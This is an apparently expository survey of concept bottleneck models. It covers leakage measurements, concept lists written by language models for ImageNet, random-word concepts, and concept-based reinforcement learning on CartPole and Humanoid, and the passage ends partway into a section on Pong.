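*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two leakage figures for each of four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is the same comparison for a pair of concepts: how far one predicted value gives away the other, beyond what the true values would reveal. Both figures are averages and should be zero for a model whose predicted values contain no information beyond the concepts.

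| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The figures come from one training run per design, so small differences mean little. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that richer representations tend to leak more, and the concept embedding model did leak almost twice as much as the ordinary bottleneck. ProbCBM leaked the most, although its output had changed least when Raman and colleagues covered parts of the birds, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

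ECBM's near-zero leakage scores are the most misleading in the table. ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values don't have to carry extra information. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the answer depends on the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, which treats any direct path from the input to the label predictor as a route for leakage.

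### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches f. The 0.9 and the 0.7 both become 1, so f can no longer distinguish the two species. This removes the leak, but also the accuracy that depended on it. Havasi and colleagues attribute the poorer performance of such *hard* models to incomplete concept lists and to the fact that the models usually predict each concept separately.

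Predicting concepts separately causes trouble when they exclude one another. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model draws the two answers independently, a quarter of the draws have both and another quarter have neither. A soft model can learn to interpret the pair of scores, but a hard model passes on these impossible combinations. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, so that predicting fur lowers the probability of scales. They report that this made both the concepts and the corrected answers more accurate than in soft models. However, it makes the correction procedure more complicated, because changing one concept affects the others.

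Rounding does not always stop leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers to a modest number of random, meaningless questions could still capture a good deal about handwritten digits. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and the bird model has 112 values. Rounding also hides doubt, since the model has to mark a wing behind a branch as either black or not black. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) try to keep the doubt without the leakage by using Monte-Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times while randomly switching off parts of the network. They report that the resulting soft scores do not contain leaked information.

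Independent training is another remedy. Because f is trained on the true concept labels, it cannot learn a threshold at 0.8. On the bird data, the independently trained model had an error rate of 24.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the joint model.

Some extra information may get through even then. In the tests with a single knee finding, the independent model was slightly more accurate with its own predicted value than with the radiologist's for six of the ten findings, with errors of 0.58 and 0.62 for one of them. This need not be harmful, since a score halfway between two recorded spur sizes may simply measure the spur more finely. Independent training also uses the same g as sequential training, so a model that infers the tail colour from the head still does so.

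A third approach adds unnamed values to hold the missing information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one such value to the model with the missing third number, training did not consistently make it represent that number, and it sometimes carried information about the two named concepts. Havasi and colleagues kept the named concepts as yes-or-no values and added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values. They report that this brought the accuracy of hard models close to that of soft ones without harming the concept predictions.

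However, the decision now also depends on unnamed values that people can't interpret. These have the same drawback as the side channel in the knee models: after a user changes "black wings" to no, an unnamed value may still indicate black wings.

Havasi and colleagues reduce this problem by making the side channel optional. A small additional network estimates the usual unnamed values from the named ones, and the model can use these estimates instead of the values it computed from the photograph. A user can then compare the model's answers for the same bird with the side channel and with the named attributes alone. If the answers differ, the more accurate one probably depends on something the named attributes don't cover.

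## ImageNet: concept lists written by language models

The knee and bird models relied on people to choose the concepts and record them. ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories that Krizhevsky and colleagues used, has only category labels. Recording concepts for it by hand would be a huge job. For example, 4,505 yes-or-no questions about each of a million photographs would require about 4.5 billion answers.

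In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model, to write the list of concepts. They used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, to estimate how well each concept fits each photograph. Their final ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts. "Label-free" refers only to concept labels, and the model still learns from the category labels.

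### From a class name to a decision

The method starts with a trained image network, called the backbone, and converts it in five steps:

1. Write phrases. For each category, a program asks GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader classes it belongs to.
2. Filter the phrases. The program deletes any that are longer than 30 characters, too close in meaning to a category name or to another phrase, or without a strong CLIP match among the training photographs.
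3. Score the rest. CLIP turns each photograph and each phrase into lists of numbers of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, which tends to be high when the phrase would suit the photograph as a caption.
4. Train the concept layer. Each concept value is a weighted sum of the backbone's activations, and training adjusts the weights until the value rises and falls with CLIP's scores across the photographs. The program then deletes the concepts that still match CLIP poorly.
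5. Train the final layer. A second set of weighted sums turns the concept values into a score for each category. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, leaving 25 to 35 per category.

The filter on category names stops the model from explaining "lemon" by the concept "lemon". The fourth step gives the most weight to photographs in which a concept stands out. The program rescales the network's values and CLIP's scores so that each set has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then cubes both sets and compares them. A photograph at 2 on both scales contributes 2³ × 2³ = 64 to the match, while one at 1 on both contributes 1. Without cubing, they would contribute 4 and 1.

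Oikarinen and colleagues compared the result with the original network and with a version of it that had an equally sparse final layer but no concepts:

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.13% | 76.70% | 48.56% |
| Standard network, sparse final layer | 74.35% | 75.96% | 38.46% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 71.95% | 74.31% | 43.68% |

On ImageNet, the bottleneck lost about four percentage points of accuracy, nearly two of them from sparsity alone. On scene images, it was more accurate than the sparse network without concepts. For bird images, the researchers used 211 concepts from GPT-3 instead of the attributes that people had recorded.

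In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang et al. (2023) built a similar system with whole sentences from GPT-3. With one training photograph per category, it was 11.7 per cent more accurate than linear probes on the black-box network. With more photographs, their accuracy was comparable. The language model's descriptions therefore seem to supply useful information about the categories, at least when examples are scarce.

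### No training, or two levels

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the training as well. They collected about 5 million phrases from image captions. For a new photograph, their program retrieves the 2,048 phrases that CLIP matches to it most closely, then looks for a weighted sum of the phrases' number lists that comes close to the photograph's own list. If v is the photograph's list, F holds the phrases' lists and w the weights, the program minimises

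‖v − Fw‖² + λ‖w‖₁,

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and λ sets how strongly the program favours using few phrases. The answer is the category whose name best matches the reconstruction Fw. A user can edit the phrases or add any new one, whereas the label-free model has a fixed list.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training but predicts categories at two levels. GPT-4, a later language model, groups the categories under broader ones, such as "Tibetan mastiff" under "dog", and writes a separate list of concepts for each level. One sparse layer then predicts the broad category from general concepts such as "has fur", and another predicts the specific category from more detailed ones. Training penalises contradictory answers, such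 as "cat" with "golden retriever". It also encourages the two concept layers to have similar GradCAM maps, which is meant to make both respond to the same part of the photograph.

The team reports higher accuracy than earlier sparse bottlenecks, and says people found the explanations more interpretable and accurate. It left out even broader categories such as "animal" because their concepts would include "alive" and "breathes", which are hard to judge from a photograph.

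### "Loud music" in a silent photograph

Knab and colleagues distinguish between a concept's semantics and its grounding, which helps explain the problem with such phrases. In the label-free model, GPT-3 supplies the semantics by choosing the phrases, and CLIP supplies the grounding by tying each phrase to patterns in the photographs. The radiologists who recorded bone spurs did both jobs, since they understood the term and looked for the spur themselves. With the jobs split between two models, a phrase can make sense to the reader even if CLIP ties it to something other than what it describes.

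In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free model. Suppose a photograph shows a band on a stage, and the model reports a high value for "loud music" as a reason for answering "stage". The band might have been playing or waiting in silence, and the pixels could be exactly the same in either case. The model would then have to give both cases the same value, so that value must depend on something visible, perhaps the lights, microphones or crowd.

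The filters might not catch this. The phrase is short, differs from the category name, and probably gets high CLIP scores for concert photographs. The last filter checks the network's values against CLIP's scores, and CLIP has no access to the sound either. A user trying to correct the value has the same problem, because the photograph does not show whether the music was loud.

Visible concepts are easier to check. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them on bird photographs, using 312 attributes that people had labeled. Their system's concept accuracy was 60.49 per cent, compared with 71.61 per cent for a bottleneck trained on the human labels and 45.61 per cent for another CLIP-based model. Koh and colleagues used a different protocol, so these figures do not contradict the much lower attribute errors in their earlier bird experiment. They do suggest that matching phrases to images is a poor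 substitute for human labels when a user needs to rely on individual concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to improve the grounding with an object detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. Their program deletes phrases that never get a confident box, which should remove "loud music", and trains the concept layer on the remaining detections. However, it checks each photograph only for the phrases that the language model listed for that photograph's category. If "stripes" is on the list for zebras but not for sofas, a striped sofa gets the label "no stripes". The concept layer can then reduce its errors by recognising the category, much as the bird models could by recognising the species.

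### Random words in place of concepts

A concept bottleneck model can classify images accurately even when its concepts are nonsense, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model depends on what its concepts mean. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and, separately, with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. With either list, a label-free model correctly classified more than 85 per cent of photographs on ImageNet100, a 100-category version of ImageNet. A linear probe on the same backbone, which used no concepts, reached 91.30 per cent.

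CLIP and similar models turn any string, even a meaningless one, into a list of numbers. The score for a string such as "yeoxs" therefore varies systematically from photograph to photograph, and the final layer can use that variation.

A small example shows how the final layer can recover information from meaningless scores. Suppose the backbone has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and z₁ alone is enough to recognise zebras. The concept layer computes two values with arbitrary weights:

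- "yeoxs" = 3z₁ + z₂
- "hboxpfschan" = z₁ + 2z₂

The final layer can multiply the first by 0.4 and the second by −0.2. The z₂ terms cancel, and the sum is (1.2 − 0.2)z₁ = z₁. The model recognises zebras as well as it could from the activations directly, and its explanation is that "yeoxs" counts in favour of a zebra and "hboxpfschan" counts against. Almost any other pair of weighted sums would have worked, as long as one was not a multiple of the other.

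The same holds for longer lists. If W_c contains the weights of the concept layer and W_F those of the final layer, the output is W_F W_c z, apart from a constant, and the two sets of weights multiply into a single set applied to the activations z. Srivastava and colleagues proved how the number of concepts matters when W_c is completely random. For a classifier with weights w on d activations, a final layer on k random concepts can approximate the classifier's score with an expected squared error of at most

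λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The ImageNet backbone that Oikarinen and colleagues used has 2,048 activations. With 1,024 random concepts, the limit is half of what it would be with almost none, and with 2,048 it is zero. The label-free model had 4,505.

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer in such models is mathematically redundant. That seems too strong, because a linear concept layer may contain a good detector for stripes, and a sparse final layer cannot reproduce every possible classifier. But the random words show that high accuracy is not evidence that the concept values match their names. The same caution applies to the zero-shot system, because its version of CLIP describes each photograph with 512 numbers, and 2,048 phrases could in principle reconstruct almost any such list,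 whether or not the phrases describe the photograph.

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the concept layer, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. On ImageNet100, accuracy was then 85.47 per cent with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower with random words, or about 60 per cent. The choice of concepts therefore matters, but only partly, since guessing among 100 categories would give 1 per cent.

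They also propose a test that needs no training. For each photograph, it takes the 100 highest-scoring concepts, converts their scores into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the shares. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and highest, at ln 100 = 4.605, when all 100 score equally. On ImageNet100, entropy averaged 3.660 for the relevant concepts, 4.504 for the Roman law terms and 4.565 for the random strings. These values correspond to about 39, 90 and 96 equally strong concepts.

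The bird attributes people had chosen scored 4.305, not far below the 4.491 for Roman law on the same photographs. This may be because many birds share the same attributes, so few stand out in any one photograph. The test also measures only how selective the scores are. "Loud music" could do well on it by standing out in concert photographs, even though its value can't depend on the music.

### Five concepts per class

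In the zebra example, the final layer needed both nonsense values in order to cancel z₂. If it could use only one, z₂ would remain in the result. Limiting how many concepts each category can use should therefore hurt random concepts more than informative ones. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per category in the final layer. They compared three kinds of concept layer on the same backbones, at an NEC of 5 and averaged over six limits from 5 to 30:

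| Concept layer | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 41.49% | 61.97% | 68.91% | 73.44% |
| Label-free | 60.30% | 67.92% | 53.51% | 69.11% |
| VLG-CBM (object detector) | 73.15% | 73.98% | 75.79% | 75.82% |

On ImageNet, the label-free model was 6 points ahead of random weights on average, but almost 19 points ahead when each category could use about five concepts. The detector-based model lost less than a point at the strictest limit on concepts, though the category information in its labels may partly explain this.

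The birds are an exception, as random weights beat the label-free model by more than 15 points with five concepts per species. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to distinguish these 200 species, so even arbitrary mixtures of its activations separated them well. When Srivastava and colleagues used CLIP as the backbone instead, random weights scored 25.37 per cent, below the label-free model's 31.35. A low limit therefore doesn't rule out meaningless concepts, so a comparison with random weights on the same backbone is still necessary.

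The limit also matters for people who read the explanations. Srivastava and colleagues chose five because they expected users could inspect that many without much effort, while Oikarinen and colleagues considered decisions interpretable with 25 to 35 weights per category. Both numbers are the designers' judgments, not measured limits on what people can follow.

If a model uses more than five concepts, showing users only the five most important can leave out something that determined the answer. Srivastava and colleagues tested this in bird models by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49.21 per cent of the label-free model's answers and 81.40 per cent of those from Yang et al.'s system. It changed only 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's answers, as expected for a model that already used an average of five concepts per species.

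Even with about 30 weights per category, an explanation can be very long. A user can see why a label-free model answered "lemon" and not "orange" by comparing two lists of about 30 weights, but seeing why it chose "lemon" over all 999 alternatives requires the lists for every category, which together cover most of the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) reports that, counting across all categories, a label-free model involves an average of 4,238 of 4,521 concepts in classifying an ImageNet photograph.

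### Patterns first, names afterwards

Schrodi and colleagues reduced that number to 21 with a method that does not start from a list of phrases. Writing the phrases first assumes that the backbone represents what they describe, which may be false. Their method instead looks for patterns that recur in the backbone's activations. Put the activations of all training photographs in a table A, with one row per photograph. The method, called non-negative matrix factorisation, finds two smaller tables such that

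A ≈ U Cᵀ,

where each column of C is a pattern and each row of U gives the amounts of the patterns in one photograph, none of them negative. For ImageNet, the researchers used 3,000 patterns.

The method then measures how similar a photograph's activations are to each pattern and subtracts a learned threshold, replacing negative results with zero. If the threshold is 0.3, a similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a similarity of 0.2 becomes 0. Most patterns therefore drop out for any given photograph, and the final layer decides from the rest. The model classified 79.03 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.9 per cent for the original network and 78.09 per cent for a label-free model. (These figures are higher than those of Oikarinen and colleagues because the backbone was newer.)

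In Knab and colleagues' terms, this method starts with grounding and leaves semantics for later, so its patterns have numbers instead of names. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the similarity to pattern 1985 fell sharply, so the pattern is clearly related to that part of the picture. "Saw blade" would be a natural name, but the pattern might instead respond to metal teeth, any long metal object, or the outline of a chainsaw. Each of these names would lead a reader to different conclusions.

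Knab and colleagues describe some systems in which users examine and label the patterns, and others in which language or image-text models write the descriptions. Tapli and colleagues describe an automatic system called Discover-then-Name, which finds patterns in CLIP's number lists and gives each pattern the name whose CLIP list points in the direction closest to the pattern's. It always produces a name, even if none of the candidates fits, because one of them is always the closest.

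Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, also ask an AI system to interpret patterns after training. Their patterns are yes-or-no values, each meant to be consistently on or off for photographs of the same category. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of standard image models. But such a value may represent a group of categories instead of a visible feature. If one is on for zebras, pianos and crosswords, an AI system could plausibly call it "black and white", which would suit most of those photographs. The name would be wrong for a brown piano if the value stayed on because the network had recognised a piano.

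To judge whether a name fits a pattern, a person needs photographs that distinguish it from other possible names. For "saw blade", these would include blades without chainsaws, chainsaws with their blades hidden, and other long metal objects. Even at one minute each, judging the 3,000 ImageNet patterns would take 50 hours.

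## CartPole: the same four numbers as input and as concepts

In CartPole, a simulated task, the inputs already have names, unlike the patterns that Schrodi and colleagues found in ImageNet photographs, which someone had to name. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and an agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the usual version, lists the four numbers that the agent receives at each step: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle, and its angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing). An attempt ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, when the pole tips more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians), or after 500 steps. The agent earns one point per step, so the highest possible reward is 500.

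In another version, the agent receives pictures of the cart instead. Ye and colleagues trained an agent to predict four concepts from the pictures and to choose each push from those predictions alone. Their appendix lists the concepts as cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity, with the same limits of 2.4 and 0.2095. The agent in the standard version receives these same four quantities as raw input.

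### A state vector that already works as a concept layer

A standard CartPole agent resembles the second half of a concept bottleneck model. It has a function f that turns named values into an action, and the simulator supplies those values exactly, so the agent needs no concept predictor g.

The four numbers also rate well on the five questions. Each number always means the same thing and has a familiar name, and the list is short enough to read at a glance. A reader can check the position and angle against a single picture, but needs more than one picture to check the velocities. Any velocity can occur with any position, so changing one number alone still gives a possible state.

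Readable inputs don't guarantee a readable policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In Ye and colleagues' agent, f is a network with two layers of 64 units, or about 4,600 adjustable numbers. A person could instead write a policy with a formula such as

score = angle + 0.5 × angular velocity,

and push right when the score is positive. The weight of 0.5 is invented, but a reader can see what the rule does: it pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is about to fall.

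### What a single picture leaves out

Suppose the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right. If it is swinging back to the left at 0.4 radians per second, the score is 0.03 − 0.2 = −0.17, and the rule pushes left. If it is swinging further to the right at the same speed, the score is 0.23, and the rule pushes right. A single picture looks the same in both cases, so an agent that receives only that picture can't tell which way to push.

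Several pictures in a row contain the missing information, but small errors in reading them become large errors in velocity. Suppose the pictures are 0.02 seconds apart and someone can read the cart's position to within 0.01 units. The difference between two positions may be wrong by up to 0.02 units, which makes the velocity wrong by up to 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 unit per second. Comparing the first and last of four pictures, which are 0.06 seconds apart, reduces the largest error to about 0.33. However, this gives the average velocity over an interval in which the agent may have pushed the cart several times.

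Trained networks have the same difficulty. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, divided the four CartPole quantities into 12 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a velocity is above a certain threshold. Their image networks were at least 95 per cent accurate on the position and angle concepts, but at least 85 per cent accurate on the velocity concepts.

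### A robot with 348 named numbers

Names are much less helpful when a state vector is long. Gymnasium's *Humanoid* documents a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forward without falling. By default, its state vector has 348 entries:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Positions and joint angles | 22 |
| Their velocities | 23 |
| Mass and inertia of 13 body parts | 130 |
| Velocities of the body parts | 78 |
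| Forces from the motors at the joints | 17 |
| External forces on the body parts | 78 |

Some entries are as readable as CartPole's. Entry 0 is the height of the torso in metres, and entry 11 is the angle of the right knee. But the documentation describes only the first 45 entries individually, and it describes the other 303 in groups.

Units can mislead even when an entry has its own description. Entries 1 to 4 give the orientation of the torso, and the table lists each as an angle in radians. A note further down explains that orientations are quaternions, which use four numbers together to describe one rotation. If the robot leans forward by 30 degrees, the four numbers are

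(cos 15°, 0, sin 15°, 0) = (0.966, 0, 0.259, 0).

A reader who took 0.259 as an angle in radians would conclude that the robot was leaning by about 15 degrees, half the true amount. The squares of the four numbers must add up to 1, so changing one of them alone doesn't produce a possible orientation.

Coordinate frames cause a similar problem. MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind this robot, measures the torso's linear velocity along fixed directions in the world but its angular velocity along directions that turn with the body. mujocolab's *Entity Data*, the documentation of a related software project, warns users about this mixed convention. According to the documentation of mink, another library, it comes from the way the simulator updates quaternions. Entries 23 and 26 both have "y" in their names, but if the robot turns 90 degrees to its left, the y-velocity in entry 23 measures how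 fast it moves forward, while the y-axis for the angular velocity in entry 26 points out of its left side.

The position of an entry can change between versions of the software. An older version documented by Gymnasium had 376 entries, and the newer one dropped those that were always zero, which moved the first number for the torso's mass and inertia from entry 55 to entry 45. According to Gymnasium, some older combinations of software also set every contact force to 0, so those entries did not describe the robot even though their names were accurate.

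Many questions about a robot are about what it is doing with the objects around it, and a single joint angle is not enough to answer them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) puts a concept bottleneck inside a robot's world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. The concepts are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave, and the model predicted them with an average accuracy of 91.9 per cent.

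### Putting a bottleneck into a policy

A policy with a bottleneck has the same two parts as the knee model, g and f, but it is trained by reinforcement learning. Each X-ray came with a recorded grade, but nobody tells the cart agent which push is correct. It tries pushes and collects points, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to more points.

An earlier method, concept policy models (CPM), uses joint training with the reinforcement learning loss instead of the error in the grade. It requires concept labels for every picture the agent encounters, which came to about 4 million labels for CartPole.

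Labelling a few hundred pictures at the start would be cheaper, but those pictures come from an agent that can't yet balance the pole. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early pictures didn't cover. Consecutive pictures also look nearly the same, so labelling all of them wastes effort. LICORICE, Ye and colleagues' method, addresses these problems in three ways:

1. It alternates between the two parts. For CartPole, it divides 500 labels into four rounds of 125. In each round, the current agent collects pictures, g learns from the labeled ones, and f then learns from reward while g stays fixed.
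2. It spaces out the samples. The program keeps each picture with a probability of 0.02, or about one in 50, until it has 1,250 candidates for the round.
3. It asks for labels where networks disagree. Five concept networks, trained separately on the labels so far, predict the concepts for each candidate. The program requests labels for the 20 pictures with the most disagreement, retrains the networks and repeats the process until it has used the round's 125 labels.

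For continuous concepts such as velocity, the measure of disagreement is the variance

σ²(s) = Σᵢ (g̃ᵢ(s) − μ(s))² / (N − 1),

where g̃ᵢ(s) is the prediction of network i for picture s, μ(s) is the average prediction and N is the number of networks. Suppose the five networks predict a cart velocity of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one picture. The variance is 0.02 / 4 = 0.005. For another picture, they predict −0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1, which gives 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. A label for the second picture would probably teach them more.

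Because f learns from reward only while g is fixed, reward never changes the concept values directly. This resembles sequential training, repeated in rounds.

### What 500 labels achieved

Ye and colleagues found no earlier method designed to save concept labels in reinforcement learning, so they built three simpler ones for comparison. One labels the first 500 pictures, another labels pictures at random times, and the third spends all its labels at the start on pictures where networks disagree. The table gives the results for CartPole, averaged over five training runs:

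| Method | Labels | Share of maximum reward | Mean squared concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pictures | 500 | 23% | 0.10 |
| Random times | 500 | 34% | 0.07 |
| Disagreement, all at the start | 500 | 36% | 0.10 |
| LICORICE | 500 | 100% | 0.02 |
| CPM | about 4 million | 100% | 0.01 |

LICORICE matched the reward of CPM with about one eight-thousandth of the labels. The team also removed one part of the method at a time, and the results suggest that the alternation contributed most. The reward fell to 53 per cent of the maximum with a single round, compared with 91 per cent without the choice of pictures by disagreement and 97 per cent without the spacing. The order was different in two grid-based games, where removing the spacing or the disagreement step did more damage.

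The budget of 500 labels for one training run was close to the minimum LICORICE needed to perform well. With 400 labels, it averaged 77 per cent of the maximum reward and varied widely between runs, and with 300 it reached 28 per cent. The team chose the number of rounds by comparing reward and concept error across settings, and the budget doesn't include any labels used in those comparisons.

The labels for these results came from the simulator's code, which contains the four numbers exactly, so no person had to label the pictures. This makes CartPole a good test of whether a network can recover known quantities from pictures, but it provides little evidence about the effort of human labeling. A person could mark whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, but could hardly tell from a few pictures that a cart's velocity is 0.37.

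### Four measurements or three yes-or-no answers

Yes-or-no concepts would be easier for people to label, but they discard detail. Raman, Milani and Fang tested how well an agent can balance the pole with a few of the 12 yes-or-no concepts. With three concepts and answers that were 95 per cent accurate, the agent reached 77 per cent of the maximum reward. It reached at most 43 per cent when the answers were 85 per cent accurate, and at most 38 per cent when it had only two concepts. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight situations, so the agent has to treat many different positions of the cart and pole as the same.

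Which concepts the agent receives therefore matters a great deal. Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if leaving it out would make an agent confuse situations that require different actions. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward, with later points counting for less, if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The distance between two situations is

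D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

If ε is the largest distance between any two situations with identical concept values, using the concepts lowers the agent's reward by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², where γ is the factor that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. The selection method looks for concepts that give different values to situations that are far apart. When the concept values were exact, the CartPole agent received 159 per cent more reward with three concepts selected this way than with the best of the simpler selection methods.

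The theoretical limit gives little assurance for CartPole, however, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. With γ = 0.99, an agent can earn at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and the limit is 20,000ε. Once ε exceeds 0.005, the limit is above 100 and rules nothing out.

When networks predicted the concepts from pictures, the policy received the networks' unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no values, so information beyond the concepts themselves could leak through. For example, a score for "velocity above the threshold" may rise steadily with the velocity, which would let the policy partly recover the velocity.

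### Corrections at every step

Ye and colleagues tested interventions by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each predicted CartPole value. A program then replaced the noisy values with the true ones, one concept at a time, starting with the one whose correction helped most on its own. The noise reduced the reward considerably and each correction raised it, so the policy does use its concept values.

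The test is less informative about which concept matters most, because the same noise is much larger relative to some quantities than to others. If the values are in the units listed in the appendix, an error of 0.2 is small for a position that can range from −2.4 to 2.4, but it is almost as large as the angle from upright at which the attempt ends. The noise alone would exceed that angle nearly 30 per cent of the time.

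Corrections in CartPole also have to continue for as long as the agent acts. Correcting a velocity changes the agent's next push, and therefore where the cart goes and what the agent has to predict next, whereas correcting a bone spur changes only one grade. A program can supply the true values at every step, but a person watching a moving cart could not. Raman and colleagues found that correcting a random half of the selected CartPole concepts raised the reward by only 7 per cent, while correcting three quarters raised it by 30 per cent.

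People can still use single interventions to examine a decision. In DoorKey, a small grid game where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, Ye and colleagues changed only the concept for whether the door was open, and the agent chose a different action. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) uses interventions to study teams of agents. An agent was probably coordinating with its teammate if changing its concepts about that teammate makes the team perform worse, and probably acting alone if performance barely changes.

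### GPT-4o as the labeller

Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the exact labels with labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. For CartPole, they gave it the last four pictures and the agent's last action, and asked for the four values. Its average error was 0.24, and the agent trained on its labels reached 6 per cent of the maximum reward, or about 30 steps. Increasing the budget from 300 to 500 labels did not help.

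| Concept | Range during an attempt | Mean squared error | Square root of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −2.4 to 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cart velocity | no limit | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Pole angle | −0.2095 to 0.2095 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Pole angular velocity | no limit | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The two velocities account for almost all of the average error, as expected, since they are hard to measure. But the angle may have been just as serious a problem. An error of 0.10 radians is about half the distance from upright to failure, even though it is numerically as small as the position error. If the angles were spread evenly over the allowed range, always answering "upright" would give a mean squared error of 0.015, only slightly worse than GPT-4o's.

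The prompt made the task harder than necessary by giving the ranges for position and angle but not the time between pictures, which is needed to convert movement on the screen into a velocity. Ye and colleagues partly blame the model's lack of knowledge about the physical quantities in this simulation, which a more complete prompt might have supplied.

In DoorKey, the agent trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 83 per cent of the maximum reward, even though 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o misjudged whether the door was open 38 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The agent may have done well because many of GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent. If g learns to classify an open door as closed in certain positions, f can learn from reward how to act on that output. The agent would then play well even though the concept's value is often wrong, so a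 high reward is weak evidence that the concepts are accurate.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results do not show how well current models would label the same pictures. Finding out would take a new test, preferably with the time between pictures in the prompt. Some newer methods depend less on a model's label for each picture. *CDE* (2025) treats the output of vision-language models as a noisy training signal and doesn't let the policy act on it directly. *GRAIL* (2026) has a language model write functions that define concepts such as "left", and these functions guide the agent as it learns what each concept means in a particular game.

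## Pong: pixels, memory bytes, objects and relations

The CartPole simulator gives an agent four named quantities. An Atari game also stores positions and scores as numbers, but only the game's own program uses them, so they have no names. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves the right paddle up and down, the game moves the left one, and a side scores when the ball gets past the opposing paddle.

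### One moment, four descriptions

Suppose the ball is near the middle of the screen, heading right and slightly upwards. An agent could receive this moment in four forms:

- **Pixels.** The game's documentation from Farama gives the screen as 210 by 160 points with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers.
- **Memory.** The same documentation offers the contents of the console's memory instead: 128 bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255.
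- **Objects.** The ball is at (90, 80) and was at (86, 82) one step earlier. The agent's paddle is at (140, 120) and the opponent's at (20, 83). The second number counts pixels down from the top.
- **Relations.** The ball is 40 pixels above the agent's paddle, and the opponent's paddle is 37 pixels above it. At each step, the ball moves 4 pixels to the right and 2 up.

The ball's position and the paddles' heights are invented, but 140 and 20 are the paddles' fixed horizontal positions in *GAMEBoT* (2024), a test of how well language models reason about games. The model must also calculate a relation that takes more work, the ball's height when it reaches the agent's paddle. Here the ball is 50 pixels away horizontally and will reach the paddle in 12.5 steps. It will rise 25 pixels in that time and arrive at height 55.

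Given enough time, a person could play Pong from the objects or the relations, but not from a column of pixel values. The memory bytes are harder to classify, because the list of them is almost as short as a list of objects but is still unreadable.

### Which byte holds what

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, calls the memory a relatively compact representation of the game. The memory's 1,024 bits have to hold everything the game tracks, such as locations and timers. Unlike a single picture, they also record which way the ball is moving.

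The memory is a state vector with unlabeled entries. A byte usually keeps the same meaning over time, but a player who doesn't know what it stands for can't check its value.

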